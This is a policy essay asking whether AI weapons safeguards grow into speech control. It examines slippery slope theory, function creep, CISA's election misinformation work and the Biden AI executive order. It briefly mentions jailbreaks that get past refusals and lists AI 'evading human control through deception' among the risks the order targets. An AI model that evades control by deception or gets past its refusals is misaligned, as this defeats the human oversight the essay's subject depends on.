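# Do safeguards against catastrophic AI misuse grow into control of speech?

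## The two kinds of harm, and how one power might grow into another

AI companies restrict what their systems will do, and governments have begun to ask for some of those restrictions or to write them into law. The usual justification is fear of catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or very large damage, above all with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Few people object, for example, when a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a lethal bacterium and release it in a railway station. But critics say that such restrictions tend to widen into policing political content and alleged falsehoods, and into checking who users are. Defenders say that the restrictions can be kept firmly limited to catastrophic misuse.

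The critics fear official control over content harm, which is harm that people attribute to what a text, image or answer says, such as falsehood, bias, offence or political manipulation. A chatbot does content harm if it falsely tells users that a senator took a bribe. Such a story does damage only by influencing the people who read it, whereas a weapon recipe does damage when somebody carries it out, whatever readers think of it. To stop the story, someone must first rule on what is true.

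Some requests are hard to classify. A security engineer asks for working attack code to test an employer's servers, but a thief could use the same code. A historian asks why a cult's nerve gas killed fewer people than the cult intended, a legitimate historical question whose answer could also help someone fix the weapon's faults. A campaigner asks for leaflets urging people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. The leaflets are political speech, possibly false, and a health official may sincerely believe they will kill thousands. They could fall under a rule that defines catastrophe by the number of deaths, whatever the cause, but not under one that requires a weapon or an attack.

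### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits a use of an AI system. Companies put the most elaborate ones on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A company can build a safeguard into a model by training it on examples of requests to decline until it also declines similar requests it has not seen. The resulting rule exists only as a tendency spread across billions of numbers in the model, and outsiders find its limits by trial and error.

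A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. Engineers can make it block a new category without changing the model. Account rules apply to people rather than texts. They include terms of service, bans, identity checks, special access for vetted laboratories and reports to the police. Many of them depend on records of who asked for what.

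Law can back any of these. A statute may punish the user, require the company to keep safeguards, or require a pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before the public may use it. Some companies also agree to such testing voluntarily. Laws are published, and courts can strike them down. They also change slowly, while a company can rewrite its terms of service in an afternoon.

### How a narrow measure might lead to a broad one

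The claim that control widens is a slippery slope argument. Such arguments have a poor reputation, mostly because the people who make them seldom explain how one step leads to the next. Volokh (2003), an American law professor, tried to explain this in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A defender of weapons safeguards can correctly point to a clear difference between a nerve agent recipe and a political opinion and still not answer the worry, because for Volokh the question is whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line in the same place.

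Falling cost is the mechanism that requires the fewest assumptions about psychology. Volokh imagines a city considering cameras on its street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want a modest system without face recognition or archived tapes, and 60% want a full system with both. Suppose also that three in ten of the voters who like cameras would reject either system because of the price. The full system would then fail with 42% of the vote, but the modest one would pass with 56%, because both camera groups back it. A few years later, the city has already paid for the cameras, and the full system wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the voters who wanted only the modest system, and whose support it needed to pass, end up with the full one.

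Volokh therefore advises opponents of B to ask what A would give the government in information, tools, experience and legal power. AI safeguards can supply some of each. Identity checks produce information about users, a classifier is a tool, a testing office gains experience, and a statute may grant power to demand company records. But these can be less useful for controlling speech than the camera example suggests. A classifier for nerve agents needs chemists and a list of compounds, while one for political falsehood needs somebody to rule on the truth of new claims every day, which chemists can't help with. A system for controlling speech could reuse the point at which text can be blocked, and the staff and contracts around it.

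Evasion also adds pressure for stricter enforcement. Volokh describes voters who would mildly prefer legal marijuana but dislike a flouted law even more. In his hypothetical electorate, 50% would support a strict ban at the outset, short of the 55% he assumes it needs. A lightly enforced ban would get 60%, and once it is in force, 60% would also support enforcing it strictly. Users of AI systems keep finding jailbreaks, wordings that get past a refusal, so someone can always argue that a rule already exists and ought to be enforced. An identity check is one obvious way to enforce it.

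With changed attitudes, A does alter what people think. Most people lack the time to study most questions, so they treat existing law as evidence of what is right. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. Volokh observes that when Congress debated similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, most people on both sides took the telephone rule as correct and argued only about whether the analogy held. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, describes a slower version. It argues that privacy law ignores small intrusions, such as those from doorbell cameras and watch sensors. People grow used to being observed, and the legal threshold shifts too because it depends on social norms.

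Volokh suggests, in conjectures he calls unproven, that this effect is strong when the subject looks complicated and seems to call for experts, and when few people already feel strongly about it. Biological weapons and computer security fit that description well. But a great many people feel strongly about political speech, which is a reason to expect resistance at the point where the critics expect slippage. A safeguard against a rare disaster still has an advantage in public opinion, because in most years no disaster happens whatever anyone does, and the safeguard's sponsors can take the credit. Volokh warns about this kind of mistaken credit as a separate mechanism.

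Advocates and judges cite a precedent as authority for the next decision, and they tend to remember its rule but forget its limits. One of the three reasons for the telephone ruling, about what callers knew of the phone company's record-keeping, did not fit the internet and dropped out of the 2001 debate. Volokh quotes a South Carolina court that predicted in 1823 that future judges would "lay aside the guards and qualifications" of a new principle. People could likewise remember a law against AI help with weapons as "the state may forbid assistance with mass murder" or as "the state may decide what AI systems say".

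New officials also inherit old powers. Volokh argues that being able to stop now does not guarantee that we can stop later, because a different "we" will be deciding. An official who promises to use a power with restraint passes on the statute, the office and its budget to a successor who made no such promise. A new agency also has employees with a stake in its growth. Applying this point to AI safeguards stretches Volokh's article somewhat, because agencies and companies make most of the decisions about safeguards, while the article deals mainly with voters, legislators and judges. Volokh says he has not looked closely at executive and administrative decisions.

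The same article also contains arguments that help defenders of safeguards. When most voters have settled views and no one ranks the middle position last, voters can take the first step and refuse the next. Blocking a modest measure can anger the public and lead to a harsher one. A constitutional right that stands in the way of the next step also makes the first safer to accept. Without such a barrier, people may reject a good measure only because they fear what it could lead to, a loss that Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. On this reasoning, strong protection for speech makes weapons safeguards easier to adopt.

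### Function creep and censorship creep

Scholars of technology call this process function creep, the use of a power or system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) says that hundreds of publications a year used the term before anyone wrote a paper about the concept, and defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Imperceptibly" covers an extension that looks like more of the same. Suppose a company's classifier blocks biological weapons, then chemical weapons, then malicious code, then "dangerous misinformation". The last item resembles the others on a list of settings, but it turns a filter on technical help into a filter on opinions. "Contestable" means that calling a change creep starts an argument about whether it is acceptable but does not settle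 it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that this treats creep as an exception. It argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems, since the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. That seems right about the software, but it applies less to law, where somebody usually has to amend a text or argue for a wider reading of it.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron applied the idea to speech in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), which uses "censorship creep" for the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. In her main example, European officials threatened technology companies with new laws after the terrorist attacks of 2015. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct agreeing to review reports of illegal hate speech within twenty-four hours.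 By December, the EU's justice commissioner was also faulting them for leaving up "online radicalisation" and "fake news", categories that included speech European law did not forbid. Citron blames vague definitions, terms of service that apply worldwide, and secrecy, because an official who reports a post through a company's complaint form leaves no court record. She documents the growth of the demands well, but her evidence of wrongful deletions is weaker, and many of those she discusses are hypothetical.

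Citron also gives a counterexample: PhotoDNA, a Microsoft technology that finds copies of known child abuse images by matching them against a database run by an American non-profit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. As of 2018 it had not become a tool for censoring anything else. Citron argues that this is because the category is easy to define, the images are illegal in themselves, and a specialist body keeps the list. Terrorist videos are harder to define, because the same clip can be propaganda on one page and news on another. Weapons instructions fall somewhere between the two. An expert can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent more reliably than anyone can recognise "extremism", but a good deal of virology is as useful for making a biological weapon as for making a vaccine.

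### How governments reach speech through companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government but leaves private companies free to set their own speech rules. A government that wants to suppress speech may therefore prefer to work through a company. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a company to suppress or promote speech. In 2008 Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube take down hundreds of Al-Qaeda videos. Citron recounts that YouTube removed eighty under its own rules and left many others up. Such pressure is lawful until it becomes coercion. The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, sent threatening letters to credit card companies to make them stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ordered an injunction against such threats.

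A prior restraint is a rule that requires government permission before publishing, and US courts presume such rules unconstitutional. A mandatory review of AI models before release resembles a prior restraint, but how closely depends on whether a court treats releasing a model as speech or as selling a product.

Collateral censorship is the suppression of lawful speech by a company that wants to avoid penalties for something else. It can happen without an improper request from any official. When a company has a twenty-four-hour deadline, deleting a doubtful post is easier than judging it carefully, so the company deletes it. A company that faces ruinous fines if its model helps a terrorist has a similar reason to refuse every question about viruses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* makes the point that subtle distinctions are hard for courts to apply. The Supreme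 Court once came within one vote of dropping the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. Dropping the exception would have made speech freer, but a company worried about fines will more likely respond to the same difficulty by restricting more speech.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Weapons safeguards lead to speech control" can mean three things. The safeguards may cause speech control through the mechanisms above, the same people may want both, or speech control may arise independently, out of election disputes or campaigns to protect children, and happen to reach the same AI systems at about the same time. The remedy depends on which is true. If the safeguards are the cause, the remedy is to prevent their tools from being used to control speech, or to do without the safeguards. If the same people want both, blocking the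 safeguards will only lead them to pursue speech control by other means. If speech control arises independently, giving up protection against weapons will not make speech any freer.

The order of events alone cannot show which of these is true. Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but concedes that nobody can be sure it was one of the causes. Reuse is better evidence of causation, such as when the same database, office or classifier is put to a new purpose, or the old statute is cited as authority for the new rule. If governments without weapons safeguards adopt the same speech rules at the same pace, the safeguards probably did little to bring those rules about.

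Evidence of a shared motive comes from what the sponsors said and proposed before the first measure passed. Volokh defends what he calls the ad hominem heuristic, under which a busy voter opposes even a mild proposal if it comes from a group known to want a sweeping one. That may be a sensible way to vote, but the group's wider aims are weak evidence of what the proposal will do, because the group may never get the rest of its programme. Motive and cause can also operate together, since a first victory makes a movement look strong and wavering legislators tend to side with strong-looking movements.

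It is evidence that speech rules arose independently of the safeguards if they have separate sponsors, a separate legal basis or separate staff, or if they are older than the safeguards. The case for independence is strongest where opponents of the safeguards introduced the speech rules.

### Four questions for each case

We can look for this evidence in a particular case by asking how narrow the text of the first mandate was, what machinery the later control reused, who widened the mandate, and what stopped or reversed the widening.

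Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces the history of Swedish surveillance law. The first mandate, an act of 1973, allowed preventive phone tapping, with a court order, of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not lawfully send home. In a typical year that meant three people at most. In the late 1980s, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, official inquiries considered a wider power and rejected it, and one said further exceptions were out of the question.

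In 2007, after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, a different government gave the security service a broader power of preventive surveillance, citing the 1973 act as a precedent. That act was reused as a legal model, but working equipment has also been put to new uses. Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to fibre-optic cables in 2008 on the understanding that its work would stay separate from law enforcement, but in 2013 the police and the security service received the power to direct its collection.

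Some of the loosening added no new purpose. In 2015 the legislature lowered the standard of evidence for preventive surveillance because the old one had proved hard to meet. Naarttijärvi calls such changes safeguard rollbacks and thinks they get too little attention because they are technical. The first of the four questions therefore has to cover the protections written into a mandate as well as its stated aim.

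Sweden's own legal principles limited these powers until 2007, and afterwards the main limit came from European courts. One of their judgments led Sweden in 2019 to have prosecutors approve requests for communications metadata (records of who contacted whom, and from where), instead of the law enforcement agencies that wanted the data. The Swedish record is mixed on causation. The government did rely on the old act as a precedent, but most Western states moved in the same direction in those years, so the precedent may have made it easier to pass a law that was coming anyway.

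## The US cybersecurity agency and election falsehoods

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Congress created it in 2018, by unanimous votes in both houses, to defend federal computer networks and to help the owners of power grids, chemical plants and other essential systems defend theirs. By 2021 it had a team working on false claims about elections and vaccines, including claims by Americans. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* (2025), by the Senate Commerce Committee's staff under Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, advises Congress to remember this history before it sets up any agency for AI.

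### From voting machines to voters' beliefs

In January 2017, after Russia had interfered in the presidential election, the outgoing Obama administration designated election systems as critical infrastructure, a category for systems whose failure would do serious national damage. The designation made it easier for the Department of Homeland Security to help local officials protect polling places, voter databases and voting machines. The Senate Commerce Committee points out that as late as 2018, an adviser from CISA's predecessor described the agency's election work to senators purely as help against hacking. The agency's budget request for 2019 included no operations against disinformation.

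But Russia had also used fake social media accounts, and the department soon took an interest in those. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022) reports that in 2018 Kirstjen Nielsen, President Trump's homeland security secretary, set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force, and officials began telling platforms about false voting information. The work on speech is therefore as old as the agency itself, and its first target was, at least in name, foreign influence.

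In 2020, state and local election officials reported false posts about voting to CISA, which regularly forwarded the reports to the platforms. CISA staff called this switchboarding. In one exchange that the Senate committee reprints, a Maryland election official complained about tweets on mail-in ballots. Brian Scully, who led the CISA team, sent the complaint to Twitter, which replied that it had acted on the tweets under its own policies. CISA officials told the committee that they did not separate foreign posts from domestic ones.

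Some of the reports went through the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which connects election offices so that they can coordinate on security. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that receives funding from the department, runs it. A network for security warnings was thus also used to pass on complaints about what people were posting.

In January 2021 CISA replaced the task force with a team of fifteen full- and part-time staff working on "mis-, dis- and malinformation". According to a first-person account in HSToday, a homeland security news site, the department disbanded the task force because it had come to see domestic falsehoods as a security risk too. CISA used "misinformation" for falsehoods spread without ill intent, "disinformation" for deliberate ones, and "malinformation" for facts taken out of context to deceive or do damage. The third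 category extended the work of an agency founded to stop hackers to true statements. One official told the inspector general that the team countered all types of disinformation to respond to current events. The team also produced a toolkit on COVID-19 falsehoods.

Jen Easterly, President Biden's director of CISA, took the idea furthest in November 2021, when she told a conference that the most critical infrastructure is "our cognitive infrastructure". The reasoning behind that phrase had some logic. A false polling date can keep a voter away as effectively as a crashed database. Even a false story that keeps nobody from voting, such as one about shredded ballots, may lead people to reject the result, and an election that half the country rejects has in a sense failed. But this reasoning extends "infrastructure" to what citizens believe, and it is hard to name a political falsehood that would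 fall outside that definition.

Nobody inside the government restrained CISA. In an August 2022 audit, the inspector general faulted the department for lacking a unified strategy against disinformation. The Senate committee is right to complain that the auditors never asked whether CISA had the authority for this work.

### What the Election Integrity Partnership flagged

In the summer of 2020, Stanford students interning at CISA noticed that most election offices had nobody to watch social media for false claims about their own voting. Their idea became the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of two university centres, a social media analysis company and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The founders presented the plan to CISA on 9 July and launched the coalition later that month. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) explains that a private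 body took on the work because no federal agency had authority over election misinformation from domestic sources, and the First Amendment would probably have kept law enforcement away from it. The researchers saw this as a gap for civil society to fill, but a critic can read the same passage as describing a way around a constitutional limit.

Analysts opened a "ticket" for each claim, which could cover one post or hundreds of links. Between September and November 2020 they processed 639 tickets within their scope. About 21% concerned false information on voting procedures, such as how to sign a mail-in ballot, and 72% concerned claims that cast doubt on the result. Less than 1% involved foreign interference, so most of the work dealt with what Americans were telling each other about whether the count was honest.

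On 7 December 2020 the partnership ran a program that visited all 4,832 links from the tickets to see what Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube had done with them. The platforms had put a warning label on 21%, and Twitter had hidden another 1% behind a warning. Another 13%, about 630 links, had disappeared, though users may have deleted some of them. The program found no action on the remaining 65%. TikTok was the strictest platform, with 64% of its links gone.

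According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, 22 million tweets contained relevant keywords or links, and researchers identified 2,890 of them as possible violations of Twitter's rules. The claim that the partnership censored 22 million tweets confuses the tweets it analysed with the tweets it flagged. Only 363 tickets went to any outside organisation, and some of those were for information only. Analysts tagged Twitter on 220 and Facebook on 158. The Senate committee overstates the total when it writes that the partnership sent platforms more than 600 tickets, which the committee describes as requests to remove content.

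CISA's part in this was small and mostly indirect. In a statement of October 2022, the Election Integrity Partnership said that CISA had sent it no examples of misinformation and that it had reported nothing to platforms on CISA's behalf. The partnership's own analysts opened 79% of the tickets. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, mostly on behalf of state and local officials. The partnership excluded claims about candidates, so it took no part in the dispute over Hunter Biden's laptop.

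In other parts of their defence, the researchers understate their influence on platforms. The Stanford Internet Observatory maintains that the partnership never recommended what platforms should do, but *The Long Fuse* describes managers tagging platforms on a ticket "for action". The partnership also published a comparison of platforms' election rules and credited it with "tangible positive changes" to those rules. A stricter rule affects far more posts than a list of links does. After the election, the Observatory and its partners also widened the private side of the work by applying similar methods to rumours about COVID vaccines in a second coalition, the Virality Project.

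### The House report and the replies

In June 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, published a staff report called *The Weaponization of CISA*. According to The Washington Times (2023), the report accused CISA of using technology companies and government-funded third parties to monitor and censor Americans, moving from foreign disinformation to domestic speech, and trying to hide it. The same committee later sent inquiries to AI companies.

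CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, told Fox News that the agency "does not and has never censored speech or facilitated censorship" (*Democrats tried to censor Big Tech censorship testimony*). Kim Wyman, its senior adviser on elections and a former Republican election official, had told PolitiFact in 2022 that platforms "make their own decisions". When Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas repeated the denial to Congress in July 2023, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote to invite a correction, saying that a federal court had found otherwise.

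The two sides largely agree on who sent what to whom, and much of their quarrel is about the word "censor". The charge that CISA moved into domestic speech is well supported, including by its own documents. The charge about third parties needs qualifying. In August 2021, after the 2020 election, the National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for research connected to the partnership, but the Observatory says that no government money paid for its work on that election. The researchers also hid little, since they published their methods and figures within months.

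Wales's denial also has a weak point, the word "facilitated". Scully testified that CISA expected platforms to apply their rules to the posts it forwarded and, by the Senate committee's account, that the platforms would not otherwise have moderated those posts. CISA's messages therefore had an effect, though this doesn't establish whether the platforms felt free to ignore them. A notice in CISA's emails said that the agency would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", in response to a platform's decision. The same notice warned that the information might also go to law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which could have worried some companies.

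### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlement

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022, alleging that officials across the government had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, ruled largely for them and restricted officials' contacts with platforms. In September three appeals court judges found too little evidence that CISA had done more than try to persuade platforms. In October the same judges reversed themselves and held that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment, because it had pushed platforms towards stricter rules and told them whether posts were true. They found that CISA had "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions, which the court treats as distinct from coercing them.

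In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the defendants had caused and that an order against those defendants would prevent. Platforms had begun restricting similar posts before many of their contacts with officials, and had their own reasons for doing so. The plaintiffs could not trace particular restrictions to particular officials or show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again.

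The justices therefore never decided whether CISA had broken the law, or when an agency's persuasion becomes coercion. A month earlier, in a case about a New York insurance regulator, they had unanimously restated the general rule that officials may argue with a company but may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the three dissenters in *Murthy* as calling the conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". But their opinion was mainly about White House demands to Facebook over COVID-19 and had little to do with CISA.

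The suit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on coercion of social media companies by CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the decree lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts, on five platforms. Other users could not rely on the decree if a CISA official threatened a platform over their posts. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they don't threaten it, and they keep their authority over crimes and national-security threats.

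The government admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, according to Particle News, although Senator Eric Schmitt's office wrote in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The settlement is also poor evidence of how a court would have ruled, because by 2026 the defendant was a Trump administration that agreed with the plaintiffs.

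### The retreat, and the comparison with AI

CISA had begun to pull back well before the settlement. CyberScoop, citing a later audit, reported that the agency did not forward posts to platforms in the 2022 election cycle, and by 2024 it mostly promoted state and local officials as sources of accurate information. The Senate committee, however, says that non-profit partners took over the forwarding. The Election Integrity Partnership ended its work after the 2022 election. In early 2025 the new Trump administration shut down what remained. CISA put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave, paused its election security work for a review, and stopped funding the information-sharing centre for election offices.

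Cruz's committee is right that CISA's mandate widened, and the way it widened should worry anyone drafting a law on AI. Congress told CISA to protect infrastructure but didn't say what lay outside that purpose. Officials of both parties then extended the purpose step by step, which is function creep in Koops's sense. By the committee's own account, the switchboarding and the partnership both began under Trump, although the committee blames the Biden administration in its subtitle. An office that tests AI models for "national security risks" could expand in the same way unless a written rule confines it to weapons and attacks.

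The record is much weaker as evidence of coercion. CISA could not fine a platform or take away its licence, and nobody has produced a threat from it like those that Citron documents from European officials. Platforms took no action on about two thirds of the partnership's links. The contacts could still be harmful, because an agency with a friendly channel to a few large companies can change what millions of people see without threatening anyone. An AI company that depends on an agency's goodwill might be more accommodating than Twitter was. The result would also be harder to detect, because researchers could visit 4,832 links and count how many posts were gone, but training a model to avoid a subject leaves no missing posts to count.

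AI weapons testing is also further from speech than CISA's work was. CISA's election clients had a real problem with falsehoods and asked for help, so the demand for wider work came from people the agency already served. Chemists who test whether a model can design a nerve agent have no such clients. The committee offers little evidence beyond the analogy with CISA for its claim that a censorship regime for AI "may have been only a matter of time".

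Lawsuits, hearings and bad publicity all put pressure on CISA, but the reversal did not result from a final court judgment against it. The shutdown in 2025 followed a change of president and consisted mainly of decisions about staff and money, which a later president can undo by the same means. The shutdown also affected more than speech. The centre that lost its funding had sent platforms complaints about posts, but it had also helped thousands of local election offices defend themselves against hackers, which was the original reason for federal involvement.

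## The Biden AI order and the 2025 attack on AI safety as censorship

The federal AI programme that Republicans compared with CISA's work rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, fills 36 pages and covers biological weapons, hacking, racial bias, deepfakes, visas, tenant screening and robocalls. Its opening paragraph mentions disinformation and risks to national security in the same sentence. Within fifteen months, a new president had revoked the order and its critics were calling AI safety a form of censorship.

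### Which parts bound companies

The strictest provisions applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The examples follow the words "such as", so an official could have added others, but none of the three concerns opinions or falsehoods.

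The Commerce Department had to require developers of such models to report to the government. Until officials worked out a better test, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training plans, their defences against theft and the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers did not need permission to release a model, so the requirement was not a prior restraint.

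The order left the details of red-teaming to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". That last phrase probably refers to AI systems using tools, not to influence over elections. In July 2023 the White House had persuaded seven AI companies to sign voluntary commitments to test for a very similar list of subjects, and the corresponding item there is tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems. The voluntary list also covered a content harm, bias and discrimination, which the order left out of its mandatory interim list.

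But that list was only provisional. The order defines red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and once NIST issued guidance, companies would have to report the results of red-teaming based on it. NIST could therefore have added discrimination tests to a weapons reporting duty without a new law or order. Of everything in the order, this provision could most plausibly have extended weapons control to content, but nobody used it that way. In July 2024 NIST's new AI Safety Institute published draft guidance for developers of dual-use models, which focused on weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on regular reports that September but had not put it into force when Biden left office.

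Biden's order also restricted what some of its weapons provisions could be used for. It required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". A similar phrase limits the Department of Homeland Security's consultations with AI laboratories about CBRN risks. CISA's mandate had contained no such limit on its election work.

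The order did lead towards identity checks, though for a small group. The Commerce Department proposed regulations that would have required American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The regulations would not have applied to people who only chat with a model, and the department did not finish them in Biden's term.

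Other parts of the order dealt with content harm. Section 4.5 asked the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-made material and of preventing sexual images of children, and then to write guidance on tools for authenticating content and detecting AI-made material. The White House budget office was then to tell agencies how to label their own publications so that people could recognise them as genuine. Section 7 told agencies to apply civil rights law to algorithms used in sentencing, hiring, housing and public benefits. A program that rejects tenants because of their race isn't expressing an opinion, so censorship is a poor description of a ban on it.

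The clause closest to speech control is in section 10, which covers the government's own use of AI. It directed the White House budget office to recommend safeguards to agencies against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. People apply the words "misleading" and "inflammatory" to political speech they dislike. Agencies may decide what their own chatbots tell the public, but the government is also a very large customer, and a company that adjusts a model to please federal buyers may sell the same model to everyone else. The neighbouring clause gave CISA a part in developing advice on red-teaming generative AI, less than two years after its director had spoken of "cognitive infrastructure", so anyone who knew that history had reason to read section 10 carefully.

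| Subject | Section of the order | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest models, including weapons and cyber tests | 4.2(a) | Developers, under the Defense Production Act |
| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | 4.2(c) and (d) | Cloud companies, once the Commerce Department had issued rules |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 4.4(b) | Scientists with federal funding, through their choice of supplier |
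| Labels, watermarks and detection | 4.5 | The Commerce Department, by writing guidance; agencies, for official publications |
| Discrimination | 7 | Mainly agencies, under existing civil rights law |
| "Misleading" or "inflammatory" outputs | 10.1(b) | Nobody outside government; advice to agencies |

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. The new duties the order placed directly on AI developers concerned security.

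### NIST's twelve risks

The order also told NIST to write a generative AI companion to the voluntary risk framework it had published in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the resulting "generative AI profile" (AI 600-1), describes twelve risks and suggests more than two hundred actions to reduce them, which organisations were not legally required to take. The risks include weapons information, hateful content, bias, "information integrity", cybersecurity, copyright and environmental damage.

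NIST was rather cautious about weapons in 2024, reporting that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Models have become far more capable since then, and in 2026 the government returned to testing them, mainly for cyber risk. But in 2024 NIST had better evidence of harm from content, such as a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread widely and briefly pushed down the stock market. A sceptic could easily conclude that NIST had included weapons to lend weight to its other concerns.

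NIST uses "information integrity" to mean that people can trace information to its source and tell fact from opinion and fiction. Many of the suggestions under this heading concern provenance, the record of where a picture or text came from, because NIST's working group had chosen provenance as one of its four topics. A few go much further and suggest that organisations fact-check their models' output, consider "objectionable" and "untruthful" output when ranking a system's risks, and install filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". NIST also advises having a plan to halt the development or release of a system whose risks are unacceptable, and it tags that advice with three risks: weapons, cybersecurity and information integrity. It lists "discouraging anonymous use" among general governance tools.

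Much of this is less sinister in context. NIST was writing for any organisation that uses generative AI, including hospitals and banks, and its main worry about false output is that models make things up. Its example is an invented detail in a patient's record that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. A hospital that filters out such errors is not censoring anybody. But the wording is broad enough that a filter against "false" content could equally apply to a chatbot's answers about vaccines or elections, and NIST did not say that political claims were out of scope.

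NIST advises organisations to check output for "harmful content, potential misinformation, and CBRN-related or NCII content" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and NCII means intimate images shared without consent). The House Judiciary Committee's staff later quoted this line without the part about weapons. The cut made NIST's advice look like a rule only about speech. It also left out the evidence for the committee's better argument, which is that a federal agency had put misinformation and weapons into a single instruction. Elsewhere NIST does separate the two, recommending a test plan for weapons and cyberattacks alone and advising organisations to involve national security professionals where a system raises risks of that kind.

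### How the accusation took shape

Opponents attacked the order's politics before they had examined any correspondence with AI companies. In July 2024 the Republican election platform promised to repeal it because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. House Republicans already had a model for a more specific charge, that the White House was pressing companies to censor speech. The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) describes a months-long campaign in which White House officials pressed Facebook, Google and Amazon over books, videos and posts. The committee found that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies by the end of 2021 in ways that addressed the criticism.

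On 18 December 2024 the committee's Republican staff applied this pattern to AI in a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They argued that the Biden administration was trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. As evidence they cited the order, NIST's guidance, foreign laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and federal research grants for software that detects misinformation. The grants paid for AI to police social media and did not affect what a chatbot may answer. The staff recommended that federal officials stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when those decisions concern misinformation or bias. Congress could adopt that rule without ending any weapons tests.

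MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025), a notice from a legal news service, reports that the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to sixteen companies on 13 March 2025: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether officials had coerced the companies or colluded with them to censor speech. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the committee wanted to use the material as a basis for new legislation.

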